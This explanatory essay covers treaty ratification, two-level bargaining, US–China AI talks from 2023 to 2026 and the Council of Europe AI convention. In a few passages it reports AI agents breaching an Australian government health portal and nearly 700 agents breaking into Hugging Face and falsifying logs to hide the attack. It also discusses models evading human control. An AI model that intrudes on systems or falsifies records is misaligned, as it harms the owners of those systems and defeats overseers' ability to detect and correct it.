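# Why international agreements on AI risk are hard to reach: winning other countries and overcoming opponents at home

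## How an international agreement becomes binding, and who can stop it

In an international agreement on AI risk, governments promise one another to limit how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, build or use advanced AI systems. The dangers that governments discuss together fall into two broad groups, misuse and malfunction. Misuse includes using a capable model to fabricate content, attack computer networks, or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Malfunction ranges from unreliable or biased output to a possible loss of human control over a system. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for such agreements, notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is, though some believe it could end in human extinction.

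A country's rules can reduce the risk from its own laboratories, but harm from AI systems crosses borders, so a state that forbids a dangerous practice at home remains exposed to the same practice abroad. A government that fears falling behind a rival also has a reason to skimp on safety. Scholefield and colleagues give both as reasons for international rules. They also make the more practical argument that because the specialised hardware AI needs comes from a global supply chain, checking who complies will probably take several governments working together.

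Negotiators sign the text they agree on, but a signature usually doesn't bind the state. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the agreement, often after a vote in its legislature. The agreement enters into force, or becomes binding, once the states its text requires have ratified it. People who took no part in the negotiations can stop it at any point in this process.

### The American forms

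In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. Americans use the word more narrowly, for an agreement to which two thirds of the senators present have consented. Any other binding agreement is an executive agreement, which the president concludes without that vote. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide for lawmakers, divides executive agreements by whether the president's authority comes from an earlier treaty, from Congress, or from the president's own constitutional powers. A political commitment is a promise that has no legal force.

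| Form | What it needs at home | How a later president can leave it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Consent of two thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the president | By giving notice, in modern practice without asking Congress | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A law passed by both houses, before or after the negotiation | By giving notice, unless the law restricts this; some scholars dispute the power | North American Free Trade Agreement, 1992 |
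| Sole executive agreement | No vote, if the subject falls within the president's own powers | Alone | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 |
| Political commitment | No vote | Alone, with no legal breach | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

The two-thirds rule is the hardest of these tests. If all hundred senators attend, 34 of them can defeat a treaty that the president and the other 66 want. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, and the president can't ratify without accepting them. If senators change the text, the other governments have to agree to the change, and some may refuse. Britain accepted such a change in the 1790s, when the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty.

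Many treaties never reach a vote. The Law of the Sea convention had been in the Senate since 1994 when hearings began in the fall of 2007 (Hathaway 2008). President Obama submitted 38 treaties in eight years, and the Senate approved 15 of them while he was in office, according to Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* Presidents have responded by making executive agreements, which don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. These make up more than 90% of US international agreements, according to estimates that Mulligan cites.

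It is unclear whether a president could do the same with an AI agreement, because no court has drawn the line between what must be a treaty and what need not be, and judges have tended to leave the choice to politicians. The State Department considers several factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the effect on state laws, the need for new legislation, past practice and the preference of Congress. Senators have pressed their claim hardest on arms control. When they consented to treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, they declared that they would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments only as treaties. The statute on the subject also allows such limits if Congress passes a law, and Congress approved the first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union that way in 1972. A cap on training AI models doesn't fit neatly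 under either arms control or technology regulation, so a senator who wanted a veto would use the first label and a president who wanted to avoid one would use the second.

An agreement that restricts private companies, whatever it is called, will probably need domestic law behind it. Some international commitments take effect directly in American courts, but many do not until Congress passes legislation. A president can avoid that step only where existing statutes grant the necessary power. A treaty that wins 67 votes in the Senate may therefore still need a majority in the House.

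The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for most of the 19th century presidents and legislators shared the decision to withdraw. Presidents took it over in the 20th century. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court had the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that the president alone has the power to withdraw, so Congress couldn't require 120 days' notice before the United States left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed surveillance flights. That opinion binds only the executive branch, but foreign governments have to consider it when deciding whether to trust an American promise. The law that Congress passes to carry out an AI agreement may be harder to undo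 than the rest of the agreement, because only Congress can repeal a statute.

Political commitments avoid all of this, which explains their appeal. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) found that these instruments had traditionally escaped the domestic requirements for binding agreements, including the duty to tell Congress. A law that took effect in 2023 requires reports to Congress on the significant ones, but the reports don't give legislators anything to vote on, and commitments made under defence or intelligence powers are exempt. *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, a July 2026 commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, cited government auditors who found that nearly a third of 311 agreements and non-binding instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 had reached Congress late.

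### Approval in China, the EU, the UK and Japan

In China, the State Council, the central government's cabinet, negotiates international agreements. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then acts on its decision. The Standing Committee is very unlikely to reject an agreement openly, because the Communist Party's leadership settles the matter first. The decisive bargaining takes place in private before the vote, among party leaders, ministries and the military.

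The European Union's process is longer. The Commission usually negotiates, on a mandate from the Council, which represents the member governments. The Council then concludes the agreement, normally by a qualified majority of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, and the European Parliament must consent to most major agreements. If the agreement also touches powers that the member states have kept for themselves, each of the 27 must ratify it under its own rules. National security is one of those powers, so an AI agreement with a military side could easily need all 27 ratifications. Even a regional government can then cause delay, as Wallonia in Belgium did in 2016 when it held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

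Ratifying a treaty requires much less in Britain, where the government lays it before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither house objects. The House of Commons can vote to block ratification, repeatedly if necessary, but no vote is required. Because treaties don't change British law by themselves, Parliament still has to pass any legislation the agreement needs. In Japan, the cabinet concludes treaties with the approval of the Diet, the national legislature. An ordinary majority is enough, and the lower house prevails if the two houses can't agree or the upper house takes no action within 30 days.

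None of these four requires a two-thirds vote in a legislative chamber. A British or Japanese prime minister with a reliable majority can usually deliver on a signed agreement, but an American president often can't, and negotiating partners know this.

### Playing at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of this predicament, describing each national leader as playing at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, while legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic one. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other, yet both games have to end in the same agreement. Putnam used "ratification" to mean any decision at home that an agreement needs in order to take effect, with or without a formal vote. Ratification in this sense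 fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to go along with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund.

His central concept is the win-set, the set of all possible agreements that would win ratification at home. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating limits on AI training, and every possible deal has a score for strictness from 0 (no restriction) to 100 (a complete ban). A's legislature will accept anything up to 40. B's will accept anything from 30 upward, because it thinks a weaker deal isn't worth the trouble. Any deal between 30 and 40 can pass both legislatures.

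Suppose A now requires a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority to approve a deal. A's hundred legislators can be ranked from most to least willing by the strictest deal each would accept. The 51st legislator sets A's limit under majority rule, and the 67th sets it under the two-thirds rule. If the 51st would accept up to 40 and the 67th only up to 25, the new rule lowers A's limit from 40 to 25. B still wants at least 30, so no deal is possible, even though no legislator in either country has changed their mind.

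A milder change would have worked in A's favour. If the limit had dropped to 33, a deal would still have been possible, but only between 30 and 33, close to the looser terms that A prefers. The economist Thomas Schelling described this general effect in 1960: a negotiator who is visibly unable to concede more can win better terms, because the other side must either give way or get no deal. American diplomats have acted on this idea, which later scholars call the Schelling conjecture. Putnam reports that during the Panama Canal negotiations, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

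The tactic has limits. Schelling himself pointed out that it can end in stalemate, which would happen here if slightly tighter constraints at home lowered 33 to 25. It also works only if the other side believes the warning. Every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate trouble at home, and governments are generally poor at reading each other's domestic politics, so a true warning can sound like a bluff. Even a convincing warning can backfire, because a partner who doubts that the other side can deliver will ask for more in return. Putnam observes that representatives of an entrenched dictatorship have a harder time using the tactic, since they can less credibly claim that opinion at home forbids a concession. And "better terms" are of doubtful value when an agreement is supposed to reduce a danger that both countries share, because a negotiator who holds the deal down to 31 leaves both with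 a weaker limit.

Leaders with weak control at home may also break promises they meant to keep, because they can't get them ratified. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. Much of the theory of cooperation is about what he calls voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it benefits from cheating. Inspectors and satellites may help with voluntary defection, but they don't help when a leader can't get an agreement ratified, and from abroad it can be hard to tell which has occurred.

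The size of a win-set depends on voting rules and on how legislators view the alternative to a deal, which is having no deal rather than a better one they can imagine. Legislators who think their country would lose little without an agreement are hard to satisfy, and Putnam expected this attitude to be more common in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. People disagree about how much harm would come from having no agreement on AI, and those who consider a loss of control far-fetched will see only the drawbacks of restraint.

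Division at home can sometimes help a government reach an agreement. Putnam built his theory on a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. In each government, a faction already wanted what the foreigners were demanding but was losing the argument until foreign pressure helped it win. In Putnam's numerical example, 45% of voters at home would accept only agreement X, 45% would accept only agreement Y, and 10% would accept either. Each agreement then has 55% support against no agreement, so the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other country prefers. If 90% would accept only X, the negotiator can bring home only X.

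That encouraging result depends on majority rule, though. Under a two-thirds rule, 55% isn't enough to pass either X or Y, so the divided country can't ratify anything.

### How many states have to say yes

An agreement between two countries needs domestic approval in both, and each further country whose consent is required adds another approval to win. Suppose each required state has a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them ratify is 81% for two states and 35% for ten. It falls to about 1% for 44, the number of named states that must all ratify the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests before it can enter into force. For an even chance that all 44 ratify, each would need a more than 98% chance of ratifying.

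Governments watch one another, so assuming they decide independently is too pessimistic in one respect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a leading power backs the agreement. Each required state has a 99% chance of ratifying if that power backs it and a 54% chance if it doesn't. Each state's overall chance is still 90%, but the chance that all of them ratify is much higher than if they decided independently.

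| Required states | Each decides independently | All respond to the leading power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 84% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% |
| 44 | 1% | 51% |

A state that knows the agreement can't take effect without it may also hold out for a reward, and the fewer holdouts remain, the more each can demand. The chance of success also depends on which states must ratify. If 44 states must ratify, and 43 are certain to do so but the last has only a 10% chance, the agreement has a 10% chance of taking effect, and all the remaining effort should go to persuading that state.

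The usual remedy is a side payment, a benefit on some other matter, such as trade, aid or security, that wins the consent of a state or of a group inside it. If side payments raise each of ten independent states' chance of consenting from 90% to 98%, the chance that all ten consent rises from 35% to 82%. Putnam advises judging a side payment by how much it improves the odds of ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole. A generous trade concession does nothing for ratification if it pleases only legislators who were already in favour, so a smaller one that wins over an undecided legislator is more useful.

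Drafters can also improve an agreement's chances by requiring fewer ratifications. On the same assumptions, an agreement that takes effect once any eight of ten states have ratified has a 93% chance of doing so, compared with 35% if all ten must ratify. Drafters can also begin with a smaller group, perhaps only the states that could build the most dangerous systems. The drawback is that some countries stay outside the agreement, and the restricted work may move to them.

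### Who sits at the domestic table

Domestic elites here are the officials, legislators, military and scientific leaders, company heads and donors whose opposition is enough to block an agreement. Some have a formal vote. Others have expertise the government can't do without, money a politician needs, or control of the laboratories that would have to comply. Such elites also exist outside democracies. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty because of how officials interpreted the constitution of the time.

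Some groups oppose an agreement because it would take something from them, such as revenue from a company, a weapon from an armed service, or authority from a ministry. Such groups tend to have more influence than their size would suggest, since people who stand to lose a lot will fight an agreement, while people who would each gain only a little don't campaign for it. They also tend to hold the most extreme position on their own subject. In the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. Putnam argues that if each had written the American position on its own topic, no other country could have ratified the result.

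Other officials oppose an agreement out of conviction. They may believe that the other side will cheat, or that the danger is exaggerated, and would believe it even with nothing personally at stake. Compensation doesn't address these beliefs, but better inspection or new evidence might change them. Party rivalry can also lead legislators to vote against a text they would have supported from a president of their own party, because a success for the rival party could hurt them at the next election. Changing the text won't do much to win their votes, but sharing the credit or waiting for another president might.

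Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these motives is at work, partly because people acting from interest or rivalry tend to claim conviction. The defeat of the Treaty of Versailles in the US Senate involved a mixture of them all. Some Americans thought the treaty too harsh on Germany and others thought it too lenient. President Wilson, a Democrat, toured the country to rally support and failed. His chief opponent, Henry Cabot Lodge, led the Republicans in the Senate and had stated objections to the text, but Putnam suggests that he may have been willing to vote the treaty down in the hope that a second round of negotiation would produce one he liked better.

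## US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The United States and China build the world's most capable AI systems, and since 2023 their governments have talked directly about the dangers. The talks have produced some political commitments and, more often, announcements of further talks. Neither government has asked its legislature to approve any of these. Most of the record consists of readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately after a meeting, and comparing them is the best way to find out how much the two sides have agreed on.

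### From San Francisco to Beijing

President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Both sides called the talks constructive. The American side said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

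Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on the most precise statement of the talks. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary made the same point. The statement covers a single decision that only the highest leaders would make, so it is fairly clear what would violate it. However, it came with no inspections, and neither government was openly planning to give that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing.

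Official contact on AI safety then lapsed. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, described a two-year freeze after Geneva. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 can explain only part of the freeze, because Biden's officials didn't hold a second round in the eight months between Geneva and his return.

The freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of upcoming talks on "AI protocols", which he ranked among the visit's three most important achievements. Bessent's term suggests a set of rules, but what followed was closer to the dialogue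 China described, which committed the two sides only to talking.

The summit also set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* pointed out that this phrase left AI, advanced chips and export controls outside the board's work. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the visit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

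### The September dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry gave almost the same account, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to create a "China-US AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November.

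The two governments differed about what to call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology in general. Asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it valued the American position and respected the American wording, according to Zhao's (2026) report for the state broadcaster, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The ministry didn't say it had agreed to use the term, and it kept writing "AI". This matters little while neither side has promised much, but a binding agreement would need one definition of the systems it covers, and the two governments gave different accounts even of what to call them.

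CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though the analysts it cited valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The AI dialogue also held its first session in September, led by Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. They also lead the trade talks, and UDN reported that officials were preparing the next AI session through the trade channel. This overlap gives the dialogue senior attention, but makes it easy for either side to ask for a trade concession in return for one on safety.

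### Three accounts of Shenzhen

The two presidents met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit. Three accounts of what they agreed on AI soon followed. The accounts differ on what the agreement covered and how firm it was.

| Who gave the account | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, at the White House, 20 November | "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" | AI in general, with no details |
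| Bessent, on the television channel CNBC, 20 November | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; it must not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Military use |
| Chinese readout of Xi's remarks, 19 November | The two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" | AI in general, with no mention of weapons |

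Trump was describing something the two governments would do later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them, or how they would apply in each country.

Bessent made the most specific claim, saying in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is also the least documented claim. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it.

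Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese wording from Xinhua. A fuller version in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination. Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent said, since AI under human control could include AI in weapons. But in it Xi says only what he thinks the two countries should do, which is less than an agreement, and he mentions no limits on military systems.

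The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments published, required human "control" over one kind of decision. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but requires only that humans be "involved". A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it; for example, an officer who has a few seconds to approve each target that a system proposes may approve whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

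The two halves of Bessent's statement also differ in scope, since the first applies to "any military decisions" that an AI system makes and the second only to "major military actions". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander must confirm each attack. Neither government has answered, and, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed, neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be difficult even with good will, because outsiders can't see whether a person or a program chose a target.

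### Why Trump wants an agreement of two

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day he announced guardrails with Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Yet Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

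Trump's remarks are consistent if he mainly objects to letting many countries write the rules. He told reporters that the United States leads in AI, China is second, and nobody else is close. On that view, including a third country would require another government's approval without reducing the danger much. Some of the apparent inconsistency may also come from a politician speaking loosely to different audiences.

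A two-power deal also lets Trump keep out any text he doesn't agree to, and no international body interprets it afterwards. In a wider negotiation, he would face governments that have few leading AI companies of their own but millions of citizens using American products. They therefore have good reasons to want rules for American companies, and could insist on such rules before agreeing to a deal. Xi can make demands too, but he is the only counterpart Trump has to satisfy in a two-power deal.

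Trump also stood to gain political credit. James Chen, a specialist in diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win" after his party's losses in the November midterm elections, and that Xi had given him a stage. A committee text with dozens of signatories would have been a less visible success.

AI risks also affect countries left out of the US–China talks. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, breached a government health data portal there. A channel between only Washington and Beijing would not cover an incident like that.

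### What the two presidents gain and lose by avoiding ratification

Speed is the clearest gain from avoiding legally binding commitments. The presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and by late September their officials had held a session and agreed on an incident channel. No American president could have counted on getting a treaty through the Senate that quickly. Trump didn't need an executive agreement either, because he hadn't made a legally binding promise.

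Agreement was easier because there were only two parties and the wording was vague. If the September text had defined an "incident", the two sides would have had to decide whether the theft of an AI model counts, and each would have considered which thefts it might later have to explain. Leaving the word undefined let them agree at once, but it only postponed the argument, which may return during an emergency, when they would have the least time to settle it.

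However, such promises don't bind a successor. Trump could have dropped Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without telling anyone. Bessent's remarks suggest that the current administration holds a similar view, but that depends on Trump's judgement, not on Biden's promise, and the next president will be just as free to change course. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029.

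China faces more uncertainty than the United States about whether the other side's promises will outlast the leader who made them, since Xi has no fixed date for leaving office. Chinese officials therefore have a reason to avoid making lasting concessions in return for an American promise that may end when the president leaves office.

The next president could still withdraw from a ratified treaty, but the required notice would give the other side time to react. When a president seeks Congress's consent, legislators can also read the text and question the people who wrote it, whereas an understanding stated only in a television interview gives them no text to read.

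### How an incident report would reach Beijing

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it needs more than a telephone line and someone to answer it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the channel should handle incidents such as an accidental attack on a hospital. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network and shut it down, several things would have to happen before the Chinese government got a useful call.

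The company first has to notice that its agents are responsible, which can take days. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had likely been responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would have spent that week without knowing who had attacked it.

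Next, the company has to tell its own government, which it may hesitate to do because a report can expose it to lawsuits and embarrassment. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the American official on the line may know no more about an incident at a US company than the Chinese official does.

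The governments then need a threshold for calling. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, while Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor intrusions, but the governments could miss the early signs of a major incident if they set it high. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. Triolo thinks each side would need technical staff for the work, perhaps in an existing AI safety institute.

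Finally, the Chinese government has to believe what it hears. A government that had ordered an attack would have reason to call it an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quoted before the Shenzhen meeting, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Technical records might help, but they could reveal how an American company's systems work or where they are weak. Triolo said that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

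The second step, the duty to report, could require a new law from Congress, unless an existing statute already lets the president impose it. A new bill would give AI companies a chance to lobby against the duty. Opponents had no vote on the channel, but they could still leave it with little to transmit by blocking the duty. Trump may not press them hard. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

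China probably has less to build than the United States, because its regulators already require companies to register and test AI models and could add a reporting duty to that system. It is unclear whether they would share embarrassing reports with Washington.

More ambitious topics would increase the need for domestic law. Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The governments can exchange methods without a new law, but the United States, at least, would need one to promise that every developer will use them.

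### Chips and the limits of cooperation

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that can't buy these chips can rent computing power from data centres abroad that have them, so the new rule requires a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

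China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and promised countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. In a 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily had already accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Even so, CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in the Chinese readout. Both governments evidently wanted to keep the dispute from disrupting the meeting, so they made no visible progress on resolving it.

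The American side sees the restrictions and the talks as compatible. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, told CNBC that Chinese AI models were dangerous, that attackers were using them, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. That position rules out any agreement that would slow those laboratories down. He can still discuss hotlines, testing and human control of weapons, none of which would obviously cause the United States to lose its lead.

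Chan argued that Trump's confidence in this lead gives him more room to approve talks. If so, his willingness could shrink as China catches up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks about cooperation. Any American president would find it hard to defend at home a limit that let China catch up, but freezing the present positions would leave China behind. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

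Disagreement in Washington adds to the difficulty. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting certain sales, though he later played this down. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Chinese officials see an internal fight and "don't really know who they can talk to". She thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks. Other analysts had expected the scandal to do little damage, and the leaders later discussed AI in Shenzhen, so her concern applies more to the detailed work officials must do afterwards.

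Congress can also upset the arrangement without voting on it. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, told CNA that such controls were likely to be a "pretty big red line" for Beijing. After the United States extended export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in many high-technology products. Both governments suspended those measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027.

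UDN reported that the next AI dialogue session would be on 27 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials could use the November session to turn "joint guardrails" into a text for their presidents. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more competitive after a new US Congress arrives in January.

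### Safety in parallel, or binding terms

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thinks the two countries should stop treating a binding agreement as the immediate goal. In Sheehan (2026), *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does. The governments would meet to share warnings and methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Each would also learn how seriously the other takes the problem.

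His case rests partly on the fact that leading scientists don't yet know how to keep more powerful systems safe. He therefore thinks it matters more for both countries to get better at this than to promise to do the same things. He accepts that some safety methods also make models more capable, and would share one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He also doesn't ask either government to trust the other. An American official can't verify a Chinese assurance just by hearing it, but can often tell in conversation whether the Chinese side has thought hard about a risk.

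Those who want binding terms, including the campaigners who have drafted US–China treaties, can reply that national self-interest leads countries to take too few precautions. For example, a precaution might cost a country $10 billion and reduce the expected damage from AI accidents by $8 billion at home and $8 billion in the other country. Neither country would take it alone, since it would spend $10 billion to save itself $8 billion. If both took it, each would spend $10 billion and avoid $16 billion in expected damage. A binding agreement to do so would leave both better off than if each acted only in its own interest.

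Sheehan's approach could still work if the talks changed those numbers. Shared testing methods might cut the cost of the precaution from 10 to 7, or new evidence might convince each government that the precaution would prevent 12 in damage at home. In either case, both governments would adopt it without a treaty. Under the binding agreement, each government would have a reason to cheat, because once the other country has taken the precaution, secretly skipping it saves 10 and loses only 8. The agreement would need a way to detect cheating, which the two countries don't yet have for AI.

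The disagreement is partly about where the danger comes from. Sharing knowledge could achieve a lot if governments mostly underestimate the risks to themselves or don't know how to reduce them, but it will achieve much less if they understand the risks and fear losing the race. Better information could even make the race worse if one side learned that the other was taking few precautions. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, in which case governments would have to adapt quickly.

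He is firmest about export controls on chips. If China offers to do more on safety in exchange for looser controls, he thinks the United States should refuse, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession will take them half-heartedly. That worry is reasonable for work as difficult as AI safety. But refusing would also rule out what is probably the most valuable incentive the United States could offer, and so limit the talks to measures China already wants for its own reasons.

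Safety in parallel lets the president avoid a fight over a treaty, but he still faces the same opponents. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within each country, and in the United States many of those would require action by Congress. A senator or company that would have fought a treaty can fight the domestic safety rules instead, and if they win, American officials will have less to report at the next dialogue.

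## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the wider multilateral talks

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty on AI meant to bind the countries that ratify it, and China had no part in it. The Council is a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It opened the AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, but the convention is still not in force.

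### Who took part, and what they promised

The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had called for a binding instrument, possibly open to non-members. The Council opened the negotiations, which began in 2022, to the EU and to interested non-European states that shared its values and aims. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven states joined as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

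The condition about shared values made China unlikely to get a seat from the start, and China would find it hard to join later. A state that didn't help draft the convention needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only after the convention enters into force and only if every party consents, so any one party could keep China out.

Five of the eleven observers have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) noted that five Latin American states helped draft the convention, but that no country from the "Global Majority", roughly the developing world, had signed it by July 2025. Uruguay signed that September.

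The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024 requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare agency used an AI system to decide who loses a benefit, for example, the government would have to make sure that claimants could complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. The government would also need rules against discrimination and a way of assessing the system's risks, with testing before first use where appropriate.

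Many governments could meet much of this with laws they already have, since most of the articles require them only to "adopt or maintain" measures. Each government that joins must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The convention provides for no international inspections or penalties.

The convention also does little about the most serious dangers of advanced AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found nothing in it aimed at general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed it took on no specific duty concerning such models. The convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy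 or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without the convention applying, though it might apply to a test in which an AI agent escaped and shut down a hospital's network.

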